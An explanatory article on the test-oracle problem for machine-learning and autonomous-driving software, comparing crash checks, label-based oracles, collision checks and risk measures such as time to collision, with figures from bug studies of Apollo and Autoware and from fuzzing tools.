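# Judging machine-learning systems without ground truth: crash checks, domain rules and the difficulty of specifying correct behaviour

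## What is a test oracle, and why do learned systems often lack one?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and judging whether it behaved correctly. A test oracle is any procedure, automatic or human, that decides whether a test run passes. A table of expected answers, a second program, a written rule or a person watching a screen can all serve as oracles. The computer scientist William Howden introduced the term in print in 1978.

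Oracles are hard to find for a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written instructions. In driving software, a much-studied example, nobody can look up the correct steering angle for a street scene that has never occurred before. Testers therefore use checks that don't require the right answer: whether the program stopped running, whether the car hit something, or whether it broke a rule such as stopping at a stop sign. These checks differ greatly in what they catch and how often they are wrong.

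### Judging with the answer in hand

A program that squares its input should return 9 when given 3. More generally, an output o is correct for an input i exactly when o = i², and that formula is enough to judge every possible test. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, uses the same program to introduce a formal definition. It defines a test as a sequence of stimuli (whatever the tester or the surroundings do to the system) and responses (whatever anyone can observe the system doing). An oracle D is a function from such sequences to true or false, and it may be partial, giving no verdict for some runs. Responses include running time as well as the printed result. Cem Kaner's essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* gives the example of a program that needs ten hours to work out 2 + 2, which is clearly broken even if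 it prints 4.

Suppose the tester cannot square numbers and needs a simpler check. One option is to reject any negative output. This check catches −9 but accepts 10 as the square of 3. Wrong behaviour that the oracle accepts is called a missed fault. Another option, which Kaner mentions, is to take the square root of the output and compare it with the input. This works for 3. For −3, the program correctly returns 9, but the square root of 9 is 3, so a naive comparison with −3 rejects the run. Acceptable behaviour that the oracle rejects is called a false alarm. Kaner concludes that every oracle is a heuristic, a useful aid that will sometimes point to the wrong decision.

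Both errors presuppose a right answer, which testers call the ground truth. It is the answer an ideal oracle would give. Barr and colleagues model it as an oracle G that covers every run and is never wrong, and they concede that nobody knows G outside the most trivial cases. They use G to define two properties of an oracle D. D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a) for every run a, which means that everything it accepts is correct and it misses no faults. D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a) for every run a, which means that it accepts everything correct and raises no false alarms. The check for negative outputs is complete but unsound, while the naive square-root check, rounding aside, is sound but incomplete.

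In model-based testing, which generates tests from a formal model of the system, the meanings of "sound" and "complete" are swapped. A sound test suite never fails a correct program, and a complete one catches every faulty program. Barr and colleagues instead use "sound" to mean that no faults are missed.

### Programs written to find the answer

Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) challenged the older assumption that a tester knows the expected output. People write some programs "in order to determine the answer in the first place". For others, the answer could be worked out in principle, but doing so would take too much effort. On her account, testers mostly have partial oracles, meaning they can recognise some wrong outputs without knowing the right one. Someone who cannot multiply 1.465732 by 2.74312 in her head can still reject 7,000,000 as the product, which is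 about 4.02.

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the source of the test's verdict. A specified oracle uses a formal specification, which might require that pushing an item onto a stack that isn't full and then popping it leaves the stack unchanged. A derived oracle uses some other artefact, such as the previous version of the program, whose results the new version should reproduce. Derived oracles also include comparisons between independent versions of a program or between related runs of one program. An implicit oracle uses rules that hold for nearly all software, such as that a crash is a fault. Where none of these is available, a human oracle judges the run. Specified oracles account for 317 of the publications, derived ones for 245 and implicit ones for 76. The remaining 56 deal with the lack of any automatic oracle, mostly by trying to reduce the human's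 work.

In this classification, a rule such as "stop at a red light" is a specified oracle for one small part of driving. A check for software crashes is an implicit oracle. It requires no knowledge of driving, so it is easy to apply but cannot detect errors specific to driving.

### The parts of a driving system

*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts of two large open-source systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. Perception processes the sensor data and detects obstacles around the car. Prediction estimates how those obstacles will move. Planning decides what the car should do, such as cruise or stop, and control turns the planned path into steering, acceleration and braking. The simulator, which is outside the car, supplies a virtual world in which the other parts can run. Most testing happens in simulation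 because time, money and law severely limit trials on real roads, as *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes.

Some newer designs drop the division and map raw sensor data directly to driving actions. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe these "end-to-end" systems in *WOD-E2E*, a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo. Such a system can be simpler and needs fewer human labels for intermediate steps, but testers have fewer intermediate results to inspect.

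In a modular driving system, one part can be faulty while the others work properly. *DriveFuzz* (2022), a study that searched automatically for faults in driving software, found two such bugs. In one, a vehicle cut in front of a car running Autoware. The laser scanner detected it and perception correctly recognised it as a vehicle, but the planner gave no command to stop. A tester who checked only perception's output would have passed that run. In the other, the car reached the bottom of a steep hill, the laser scanner registered the flat road ahead as an obstacle, and the car never moved again.

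Either bug can occur without the program stopping. The word "crash" is ambiguous here because it can also mean a car hitting a wall. A software crash is when the program or one of its processes stops improperly; Chen and colleagues list it separately from hangs and from faulty behaviour that leaves the program running. A collision is when the vehicle hits something. Either can happen without the other. A planner that ignores a vehicle cutting in may steer the car into it while every process runs normally, and a process can stop improperly while the car stands in an empty simulated street. The car stuck at the bottom of the hill had neither a software crash nor a collision.

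An oracle for an autonomous driving system has to judge a whole stretch of driving. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) treats a run as a sequence of states, each containing the position and speed of the car under test and of the other moving objects. The oracle checks this sequence against a list of properties and gives a separate pass or fail for each, so one run can pass on collisions and fail on the speed limit. Somebody still has to choose the properties. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the oracle problem an open challenge that requires a human to define the oracle. One widely used criterion is whether the car went out of bounds.

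### What labels can settle

Machine learning uses human labels as a stand-in for ground truth. Researchers set aside part of their data, have people label each item with the right answer, and measure how often the trained model agrees. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) observes that machine-learning researchers use "testing" to mean this measurement, whereas software testers want to judge the behaviour of the whole system. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) states that the data are the oracle in machine learning and can misrepresent the problem.

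A label applies to one recorded input. If a tester adds fog or a second pedestrian to the picture, the old label may no longer hold, so someone has to check it again. This is slow, and Marijan and Gotlieb count the manual labelling of test data among the main costs of testing learned models. A simulator removes part of this work. Because it places every object in its virtual street, it can supply the right answer for perception without manual labelling, but not for planning, since the pedestrian's position does not by itself determine what the car should do.

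Marijan and Gotlieb attribute the missing oracle mainly to randomness in learned systems, whose outputs can change from run to run. Randomness seems to be at most half of the explanation, because a trained network with fixed weights and no random steps returns the same output for the same picture every time, and the tester still cannot tell whether that output is right.

Labels are also wrong more often than their use as ground truth suggests. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten widely used test sets. For street scenes, the error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had annotators re-check four well-known image collections, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. In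 KITTI, a collection of street images, the number of labelled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. Many of the added objects were small or half-hidden, and some were in regions that the original labellers had deliberately set aside as "don't care". Counting only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed, the team found 961 missing labels, or 2.4% of the original total, and another 2,174 boxes in slightly the wrong place. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that the error rate for KITTI's pedestrians also depends on the criteria. A re-check of one set of images raised the number of pedestrians from 896 to 1,567, and the errors amounted to between 4% and 76% of the original count, depending on how small or doubtful a pedestrian could be and still count.

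The re-checked labels also fall short of ground truth. Experts who reviewed a sample of the new KITTI annotations found that 11.6% of visible objects were still missing, down from 41.5%.

How much label errors matter depends on the use. Both the 2021 study and Penquitt and colleagues found that correcting the labels left the ranking of models largely unchanged, which is reassuring for anyone choosing between two detectors. A stable ranking is less help to an oracle, which has to determine whether a particular output is right. If a pedestrian has no label, the test reports a false alarm when a detector finds her and misses a real fault when a detector overlooks her.

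Some inputs have no single right label. Seca asks what a model should name as the main object in a photograph of a bucket of oranges. The bucket and the oranges are both defensible answers, so a test that accepts only one will mark a reasonable answer wrong.

Driving is full of such cases, because the usual "label" for planning is the path that one driver took on one occasion. Xu and colleagues object to scoring a planner by its distance from that path, since several continuations may be reasonable. They collected 4,021 recordings of rare situations. For some of these, trained raters scored three possible paths from 0 to 10, deducting points for danger, illegality, late reactions, needless braking and inefficiency. A planner gets credit for coming close to any well-rated path. Across 19 systems entered on the public leaderboard, closeness to the recorded path and the rater-based score agreed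 only loosely. One entry, WayNet, was among the closest to the recorded paths but scored below most of the others on the rater-based score.

In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a computer search to find acceptable alternatives to recorded human driving paths. They bent each path smoothly in many directions, simulated the results against the recorded traffic, and kept at most 32 per scene that passed rule-based tests for criteria such as avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and comfort. The search yielded 2.61 million paths for 95,998 scenes, about 27 for each path a human had driven. Two paths counted as distinct if they were at least 25 centimetres apart on average, so these are not 27 different manoeuvres. A scoring formula, with no human rater, decided which paths were good enough. Even so, the recorded path is plainly one choice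 from a broad range.

In both of these projects, the other cars behave as they did in the recording. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it meets next. If the car brakes half a second earlier than the recorded driver did, a simulated pedestrian may cross in front of it instead of behind. From then on, the recording describes a different situation, and no label made in advance applies to the new one. Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues note in *Testing Machine Learning based Systems*, a review of 70 studies, that even humans can find correct behaviour hard to define in complex domains, and that without any oracle a test can detect only crashes.

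## Why is a software crash the weakest oracle, and how much does it miss?

A crash oracle rejects a run if the software crashes or hangs and accepts every other run, so a tester can use it without knowing the right answer. Riccio and colleagues note that testing researchers regard it as the weakest form of oracle. "Weakest" has a fairly exact meaning here, and experiments and bug reports give some idea of how much faulty behaviour a crash oracle misses.

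### When one oracle is stronger than another

Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, compare oracles by their verdicts on the same tests. Write o(t, p) when oracle o accepts program p on test t. Oracle o₁ is at least as powerful as oracle o₂ on a set of tests TS if

o₁(t, p) ⇒ o₂(t, p) for every test t in TS.

In words, o₂ accepts every run that o₁ accepts, so o₁ rejects every run that o₂ rejects. If o₁ also rejects at least one run that o₂ accepts, o₁ is strictly more powerful.

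An oracle that checks only whether the car stayed within the speed limit is not stronger than a crash oracle, even though it uses some knowledge of driving. If the planning process crashes while the car is waiting at the kerb, the crash oracle rejects the run, but the speed check accepts it because the car never moved. Only the speed check rejects a run in which every process works normally while the car does 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Each oracle rejects a run that the other accepts, so neither is at least as powerful as the other.

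A tester who wants a stronger oracle has to apply both the crash check and the speed check, and accept only runs that pass both. Any run that this combined oracle accepts also passes the crash check. Staats and colleagues make the same point about assertions, which are conditions that a program checks as it runs. An oracle that keeps its old assertions and adds new ones is at least as powerful as before on any set of tests.

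Whether the combination is strictly more powerful depends on the tests. If the car never speeds in any of them, the speed check changes no verdict. Staats and colleagues apply the definition only to complete oracles, which raise no false alarms. Without this restriction, the formula would rank the combined oracle above the crash oracle even if the speed check used an outdated map and its only effect was to reject lawful driving.

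Many pairs of oracles are incomparable in this sense, so Staats and colleagues add a looser measure. One oracle is better than another on a set of tests if it is more likely to detect a fault on a test drawn at random from that set. Imagine 1,000 simulated drives in which the software crashes 3 times and the car speeds 40 times. The speed check is much better by this measure, even though it can miss all three crashes. A strictly more powerful oracle is always better by this measure too, but the reverse is not always true.

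Apart from an oracle that accepts every run, which nobody would use, the crash oracle is the weakest. This is partly because many other checks also catch crashes without extra effort. For example, a tester can't compare a program's output with an expected value if the program crashes before producing any. But rule checks on a driving trace, the time-stamped record of a run, can miss crashes. If the software crashes after ten seconds, the trace may simply end there, and a speed check will pass if the car obeyed the limit until then. The tester therefore has to add a crash check explicitly.

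### From a fault to a visible failure

To expose a fault in a program, a test must first reach the faulty instruction. Running that instruction must then infect the program's internal state, meaning that some stored value becomes wrong, and the wrong value must propagate to something observable from outside. The software researcher Jeffrey Voas and colleagues used these three conditions to build a method for estimating how easily tests can expose a fault. *Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing*, a paper by Nan Li and Jeff Offutt, stresses that the oracle must also reveal the failure, which requires checking the part of the output that is wrong.

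A small program from Staats and colleagues illustrates the chain. At each step it should output the number it received one step earlier, starting with 0. By mistake, it doubles each number before storing it. Given the input 7, it stores 14 and correctly outputs the initial 0. The test has reached the fault and infected the state, but the error has not yet propagated to the output. At the next step the program outputs 14 instead of 7, and an oracle that compares outputs can reject the run.

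Staats and colleagues calculate the probability of detecting the fault for inputs between −49 and 50. An oracle that checks only the output never detects it in a test with a single input. With two random inputs, that oracle detects it with probability 0.99, missing it only when the first input is 0, and an oracle that also checks the stored number detects it with probability 0.9999. A crash oracle would never detect it, however many inputs the test had, because doubling a small number never crashes a program.

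A crash oracle detects an error only if the error stops the program. In hand-written code this happens fairly often, because programs use stored values as memory addresses, list positions or file names, and a wrong value there can cause a crash. An error in a trained network has few ways to cause one. The network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple function and repeats this layer by layer. In a typical network, the computer carries out the same operations whatever the weights are.

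A toy network computes a steering command as 0.5a + 0.2b from two numbers extracted from a camera image. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, the command is 0.22, a gentle turn to the right. If bad training data had left the weight on a at −0.5, the command would be −0.18 and the car would turn left. Both results are ordinary numbers in the permitted range, so the rest of the software processes them in the same way. Even an undefined result need not stop the program, because standard computer arithmetic can represent it as "not a number", a special value that can pass through later calculations.

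Networks sometimes crash, such as when an image has the wrong dimensions or the computer runs out of memory. These faults are usually in the code around the network. Riccio and colleagues point out that this code may have no bugs while the system still behaves incorrectly, because someone chose a poor training setting or trained it on unrepresentative data. They add that the code is mostly a fixed series of calls to a library, so a single input is often enough to run all of it. A test can then reach a fault in the code easily, but it can also execute every line without showing whether the weights are any good.

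A wrong output from a network may also do no harm. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one video frame and finds her in the next, the car may still behave correctly. Riccio and colleagues reviewed 70 papers, of which 45 tested a trained model in isolation and 19 tested a whole system. They call for more work on whether faults in a model affect the system around it.

### Crash-only oracles in research

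Riccio and colleagues also classified the oracles used in 50 papers. The largest group, 22 papers, used metamorphic oracles, which check whether related inputs give suitably related outputs. Six papers compared several implementations of the same algorithm, six compared a classifier's answers with human labels, and three checked whether tests could expose planted faults. Ten used a failure specific to the domain. Nine of those ten looked for events such as hitting a pedestrian, failing to stop at a stop sign or exceeding the speed limit, and only one used a software crash.

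One paper in 50 is a small share, probably largely because the way networks compute means that trained models rarely crash, so researchers who wait for a crash will have little to report. The review dates from 2020 and covers published research, so it cannot show how often companies rely on crash checks in their own testing. Researchers had put more effort into producing test inputs, the subject of 33 papers, than into producing oracles, the subject of 12.

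Testers can end up with a crash oracle without choosing one. *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests* (Baral and Offutt, 2019) explains that an automated test must contain code that compares the program's behaviour with what the tester expects. If the tester leaves that code out, the test still runs, but it can fail only when the program crashes.

Li and Offutt (2014), in *An Empirical Analysis of Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing*, measured how much a crash check misses. They generated tests from state machine diagrams, which show a program's possible states and the events that move it between them. They ran the same tests with eight oracles. The simplest, the "null" oracle, checked only whether the program crashed. Another checked state invariants, conditions that must hold whenever the program is in a given state. For a ticket barrier, an invariant might be that the barrier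 is down whenever the program is in the state "closed". The other six checked various parts of the program's data, either once or repeatedly.

The null oracle, which checks only for runtime exceptions (errors that interrupt a running program), performed so poorly that Li and Offutt advised testers to check more. Their larger follow-up, *Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing* (2017), compared ten new oracles with two baselines and also found that checking exceptions alone is not an effective way to reveal failures.

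In the 2017 experiment, however, oracles that checked part of the output state revealed nearly as many failures as those that checked all of it. This is consistent with the definition of power, since adding checks can never make an oracle reject fewer runs but may leave every verdict unchanged. If a banking program miscalculates a balance, for example, the same wrong figure may appear on the screen, on the receipt and in the log. If a test already checks the screen, checking the other two would reveal nothing more. Staats and colleagues also describe how longer tests give a corrupted value more time to reach the output, which reduces the advantage of inspecting internal state.

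Repeated checks were slightly more effective than single ones in the 2014 experiment but made no real difference in the 2017 one. Both papers recommend state invariants as a reasonably effective option that takes little effort. The 2014 paper advises testers with more time to check outputs and the objects passed to the program as well.

Most of the gain seems to come from adding some check of the program's behaviour to the crash check. These experiments used conventional software, whose crashes are more informative than those of a trained network. I would expect the gap between crash checks alone and behaviour checks to be, if anything, wider for a learned component.

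### Crashes among the bugs of Apollo and Autoware

Bug records from real driving software allow a rough estimate of how much a crash oracle misses. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) covers 499 bugs, 243 in Apollo and 256 in Autoware, drawn from fixes that the developers had accepted up to July 2019. At least two researchers read the code changes and discussions behind each fix and recorded the bug's cause, symptom and the component it affected.

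Of these, 53 crashed the software and 3 made it hang. Another 140 affected the driving itself. The most common driving problems involved speed control (42), the planned or predicted path (30) and lane keeping (25). In one Autoware bug, the steering became unstable when the car reached the end of its planned route.

The 56 crashes and hangs make up 11% of all the bugs. That figure slightly understates what the crash oracle catches, because the total includes 81 bugs that prevented developers from building or installing the software and 49 documentation mistakes, none of which would appear in a test drive. Without them, the share rises to 15%, or 18% if the tester also counts the 12 bugs that kept some part of the system from starting. Garcia and colleagues warn that a bug with several symptoms may appear twice in their counts, so these percentages are approximate.

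The share varies greatly between components:

| Component | Crashes | Driving symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 | 90 |
| Localization (estimating the car's position) | 11 | 13 |
| Perception | 20 | 12 |
| Map | 0 | 9 |
| Prediction | 0 | 7 |
| Control | 0 | 3 |
| Everything else | 14 | 6 |

*Counts from Garcia and colleagues, with subcomponents added together.*

Crashes outnumbered driving symptoms in perception, but planning, the component with the most bugs, had eleven driving symptoms for every crash. The map, prediction and control components had driving symptoms but no crashes, so a crash oracle would have detected no bugs in them.

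The causes of the bugs fit the account of how errors propagate. Of 15 bugs caused by misuse of memory, 10 crashed the software. Of 139 caused by an incorrectly implemented algorithm, only 12 did, while 70 affected how the vehicle drove. A program often stops when it reads the wrong part of memory, but it usually keeps running when it follows a bad plan for changing lanes.

A crash oracle also doesn't show how dangerous a bug is, because it gives the same result for a crashed display and a crashed planner. Garcia and colleagues found that the reports rarely described how a crash would affect a moving car, such as whether the car would stall or keep accelerating.

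The later study by Chen and colleagues covers 1,331 bug fixes up to November 2023, 338 in Apollo and 993 in Autoware. Each bug could have several symptoms, and the study recorded 2,473, nearly two per fix. Faults in stopping and parking account for 178 of them. The study gives no overall total for crashes, so it cannot confirm the earlier proportion. The most common repairs were general ones, such as correcting functions' return values (187 times). Among repairs specific to driving, developers most often changed how the car avoids obstacles (98 times), how it stops or parks (88) and how it handles speed (76).

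Counts like these depend on what developers notice and choose to fix. Apollo and Autoware had similar numbers of crashes in the 2020 study, 24 and 29, but Apollo had 100 driving symptoms and Autoware 40. Garcia and colleagues suggest that Apollo's developers may have paid more attention to driving bugs. Crashes also produce an error message, while a planner that brakes half a second late may never be reported, so the true share of crashes among all faults could well be lower than 11%.

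A more serious limitation is that both studies mostly cover written code. A fix in these collections is a change to the project's files. Retraining a network on more pictures of cyclists can alter millions of weights without changing any source code, so the bug counts might not include it. The studies therefore can't establish how often a trained detector or predictor is wrong, or how rarely such an error crashes the software.

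### Silent bugs in deep-learning libraries

Deep-learning libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow supply ready-made code for training and running neural networks. A fault in a library function can affect every model that uses it. Software researchers call a bug silent if it produces wrong behaviour without a crash or an error message. Florian Tambon and colleagues studied such bugs in TensorFlow and the related library Keras in a 2024 paper, and later work has built on their classification.

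*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extended it to nine types and found a fully general oracle for only one, wrong gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change in an input or weight changes the output, so a tester can check it by making a small change and measuring the effect. For three further types, a tester can run the same calculation in two ways, for example on the main processor and on a graphics processor, and compare the numbers. This catches numerical differences but not other misbehaviour. The remaining five types, which include wrong outputs, misleading messages and unexpected slowness, need an oracle written for the particular case.

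Zhang and colleagues built TransFuzz, a tool that uses large language models to write those oracles. It starts from old bug reports, 7,466 of them in the PyTorch experiment, and extracts which function failed, under what conditions and how to detect the failure. It then looks for other functions that do a similar job, assuming that programmers make similar mistakes in similar code. For each of these functions, a language model writes a test program with its own oracle. If the oracle reports a bug, a language model runs further checks to try to rule out a false alarm.

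In PyTorch, the tool found 31 previously unknown silent bugs. Fourteen were functions that did not work as expected, seven were wrong messages, four were wrong outputs, and the other six types had one bug each. One function computed a wrong gradient, which could harm a network's training without raising an error. PyTorch also failed to restore another component correctly when a user saved and reloaded it.

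Of the 31 bugs, 23 had been in one of the field's most widely used libraries for more than three years. Comparing CPU and GPU results would have exposed only one, because often both processors give the same wrong result, so the comparison misses the bug.

TransFuzz also found 25 crash bugs in PyTorch, a category in which Zhang and colleagues include exceptions, hangs and memory errors. The ratio of 31 to 25 does not indicate how common silent bugs are, since they designed TransFuzz to look for silent bugs. The age of the bugs is better evidence, because PyTorch's users and developers had years to notice them and several earlier testing tools were already searching the library for crashes.

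The tailored oracles also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 28.58% for silent bugs. In one case, the language model started from an old multiplication bug, where a × b and b × a gave different results, and wrote a test that expected a remainder function to give the same result in either order. But order matters for remainders, since 7 divided by 3 leaves 1 and 3 divided by 7 leaves 3. The test would have rejected a correct program if the tool's later checks had not filtered it out.

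Another false alarm got past every automatic check. PyTorch gave different gradients for the same network depending on whether it had first compiled the program into a faster form. The library's own developers initially marked the report as high priority, but after several rounds of discussion they decided that the differences were acceptable side effects of the optimization.

### What crash oracles do well

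The tester has to write almost nothing for a crash oracle, because the operating system already reports when a process dies and a time limit can catch hangs. The same check works for a calculator, a web browser or a driving system. A single crash oracle can serve 100,000 test programs, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that covering all nine types of silent bug in that many programs would take 900,000 separate oracles.

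This makes crash oracles well suited to fuzzing, in which a computer generates huge numbers of unusual inputs and runs the program on each. Nobody could work out the right answer for every input, but a machine can record which ones crash the program. Pathfinder, a fuzzing tool that looks only for crashes, found 24 in an older version of PyTorch, where TransFuzz found 22.

Crash oracles also transfer easily from one program to another. When Zhang and colleagues applied bug patterns from PyTorch to TensorFlow and MindSpore, they searched only for crashes and found 23 more bugs. An oracle written for a silent PyTorch bug would not transfer reliably because the libraries behave too differently, but a crash looks much the same in each.

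Some of the bugs that crash oracles find are serious. Twelve of the bugs TransFuzz found are listed in the public register of security vulnerabilities, and 11 of those were crash bugs. In driving software, Garcia and colleagues worry that a skilled attacker might use a perception crash to attack the car.

False alarms are rare but do occur. PyTorch's function for limiting numbers to a given range correctly raises an error if the user specifies neither a lower nor an upper limit, so an oracle that treated every such error as a bug would be wrong. In a driving test, the simulator may crash while the driving software is working properly. A tester still has to decide whether a program stopped improperly, but that is usually much easier than deciding whether a car should have given way.

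Testers can also strengthen a crash oracle by making more faults cause crashes. Tools called sanitizers stop a program when it misuses memory, even if it would otherwise have kept running with corrupted data. Assertions can stop a program when it violates any condition that a programmer can write down, and Staats and colleagues suggest that adding them may sometimes be a better use of effort than adding tests. If a developer makes the planner halt whenever the car exceeds the speed limit, the crash oracle will also reject speeding, but only because someone who knows about driving wrote the speed rule.

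## Is the absence of a collision enough to call driving correct?

A collision oracle rejects a run if the car under test hits something and accepts every other run. Like the crash oracle, it is a failure-only oracle, meaning that it reacts only to an obvious bad event. But it can expose bugs that leave the software running, such as the Autoware planner's failure to respond to a vehicle cutting in. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that most programs for generating dangerous traffic still aim for collisions or report them as the main result.

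Checking for collisions is appealing partly because simulators log them automatically, whereas checking who had priority at a junction requires information about lanes and signs that simulators often don't give the tester. But the check passes dangerous driving that ended well by luck, and it fails runs in which no driver could have avoided the impact or another road user caused it.

### How a simulator detects a collision

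A simulator stores the position, direction and size of every object, so it can draw a box around each one and check whether any two boxes overlap. For two parallel cars, each 4.6 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, the boxes overlap when their centres are less than 4.6 metres apart lengthwise and less than 1.8 metres apart sideways. The boxes only approximate the objects' shapes. A cyclist's box contains a lot of empty space, so a car's corner can enter it without touching the bicycle.

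A collision detector can also miss a real collision. In *ICSFuzz*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the built-in detector of CARLA, a widely used simulator, with their own box check. In one run the car's right corner hit a bicycle's rear wheel and knocked the bicycle over, but the detector reported nothing. It did report a collision in another run with almost the same positions and speeds. Such misses seem to be rare in ordinary testing, making up less than 0.03% of the collisions that DriveFuzz produced.

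Some newer simulators are trained networks that generate video of what happens next, and they may never show a collision that should occur. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a check in which people watch generated clips and record whether a collision occurs. If none does, they note how the model avoided it, such as by making the other road user swerve or fade out of the picture, moving the tested car off its prescribed path, or freezing the scene. A collision oracle would accept all of these runs.

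### Passing by luck

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* gives an example of a car joining a main road while another vehicle approaches on it. Both keep a constant speed, and they can collide only if both are within a distance d of the merge point at the same moment. If the tested car starts at distance xₑ with speed vₑ, and the other vehicle at distance xₐ with speed vₐ, this requires

|xₑ/vₑ − xₐ/vₐ| ≤ d/vₑ + d/vₐ.

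At equal speeds, the condition for a collision becomes |xₑ − xₐ| ≤ 2d. With d = 5 metres, a car that ignores the main road still passes the crash check whenever the starting distances differ by more than 10 metres. If a tester draws both distances at random between 20 and 120 metres, the car passes 81% of runs.

A green light that the car can drive through without slowing down is a poor test, because a car that ignores traffic lights would also pass. The paper's remedy is to use only tests that the car would fail if it kept its speed. An overly cautious car can also pass. A car that never moves avoids most collisions, so the tester must also check that the car reached its destination.

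Even a pass in a well-chosen test may not be repeatable. Physics calculations, image rendering and parallel processes can make a simulator behave differently on the same input, as *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) explains. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests gave inconsistent verdicts. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes one response, which is to run each test on two simulators and give more weight to results on which they agree.

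The driving software may be inconsistent too. Testers often assume that a car that can handle a hard situation can also handle an easier version of it. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* examined eight openly available driving systems and found that this assumption was false for five of them.

### Measuring danger before impact

A collision oracle does not distinguish between a car that passes 5 centimetres from a pedestrian and one that passes 5 metres from her, so testers also use graded measures of danger. The simplest is the minimum distance between the tested car and anything else during the run. This measure ignores speed, although a two-metre gap that is normal in a slow queue is alarming on a motorway.

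Time to collision takes speed into account. It is the time until impact if nobody changes speed or direction. For one vehicle following another,

time to collision = gap / (speed of rear vehicle − speed of front vehicle),

provided that the rear vehicle is faster. Suppose a car at 20 m/s is 30 metres behind a van at 12 m/s. The gap shrinks by 8 metres every second, so the time to collision is 30/8 = 3.75 seconds. If the car does nothing until the gap is 8 metres, the figure falls to 1 second. The score for a whole run is usually the lowest value reached.

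A related measure is the braking needed to avoid the collision. In the same example, the car has to slow by 8 m/s before it closes the 30-metre gap. With constant braking, this requires a deceleration of 8²/(2 × 30), or about 1.1 m/s², which is gentle. At a gap of 8 metres, it requires 4 m/s².

Time to collision also misses some risks. If two cars travel side by side at the same speed, half a metre apart, their time to collision is infinite because they are not getting closer. For crossing paths, testers can use post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a point and another reaching it. If a cyclist clears a crossing 1.2 seconds before a car arrives, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds, even though they were never on course to collide.

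Some tools combine several measures. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses a weighted sum of four, including minimum distance and the lowest time to collision. All such scores estimate risk, and a bad score doesn't prove that the car did anything wrong.

### Steering the search towards failures

Collisions are rare in random traffic, so testers use graded measures to decide which situation to try next. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *AV-FUZZER*, built an early tool of this kind and applied it to Apollo. Its score, the safety potential, is

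δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop with comfortable braking. At 20 m/s and 4 m/s² of braking, a car needs 50 metres. With 60 metres free, δ is 10. If another vehicle cuts in and leaves only 35 metres, δ drops to −15.

AV-Fuzzer represents each test as a list of manoeuvres for the surrounding vehicles. It runs a batch of tests, favours those with the lowest δ, and makes new ones by altering a manoeuvre or swapping vehicles between two tests. This is a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. When the tool finds a near miss, it tries many small variations on it. When the scores stop improving, it starts again with very different traffic.

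In 20 hours of simulation, AV-Fuzzer found 13 safety violations. A competing method based on reinforcement learning found 5, and random testing found 1. The 13 fell into five types. Another 180 hours produced 46 more violations but no new type.

One weakness of raw collision counts is that they can include many near-copies of the same failure. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that 14 of the 53 collisions found by its own tool were distinct, compared with only 4 of the 30 found by an older tool, DoppelTest.

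Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, blame the score for this lack of variety, because a search that always favours the closest approach keeps refining the same near miss. Their tool first searches for conflicts, defined as two vehicles reaching the same place within 3 seconds of each other. At this stage, a test scores one point per conflict. To create more conflicts, the tool speeds up or slows down vehicles that cross the tested car's path within 15 seconds of it.

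After five rounds, the tool takes the test with the most conflicts and spends five more rounds trying to turn them into collisions. The score is now

F = average of (3 − Δtᵢ) + (3 − Δt_min),

where Δtᵢ is the time gap in conflict i and Δt_min is the smallest gap. Two conflicts with gaps of 1 and 2 seconds give 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. The changes are also more targeted, such as making the vehicle ahead brake just before the conflict.

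The team tested Apollo on a straight road with two other vehicles, running each method three times for 1,600 search steps. MOSAT, one of the competing methods, builds tests from ready-made combinations of manoeuvres.

| Method | Collisions | Types of collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage search | 310 | 11 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 |
| Second stage only | 197 | 7 |
| Second stage only, with random changes | 123 | 4 |

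*Averages reported by Chen, Zhang and colleagues.*

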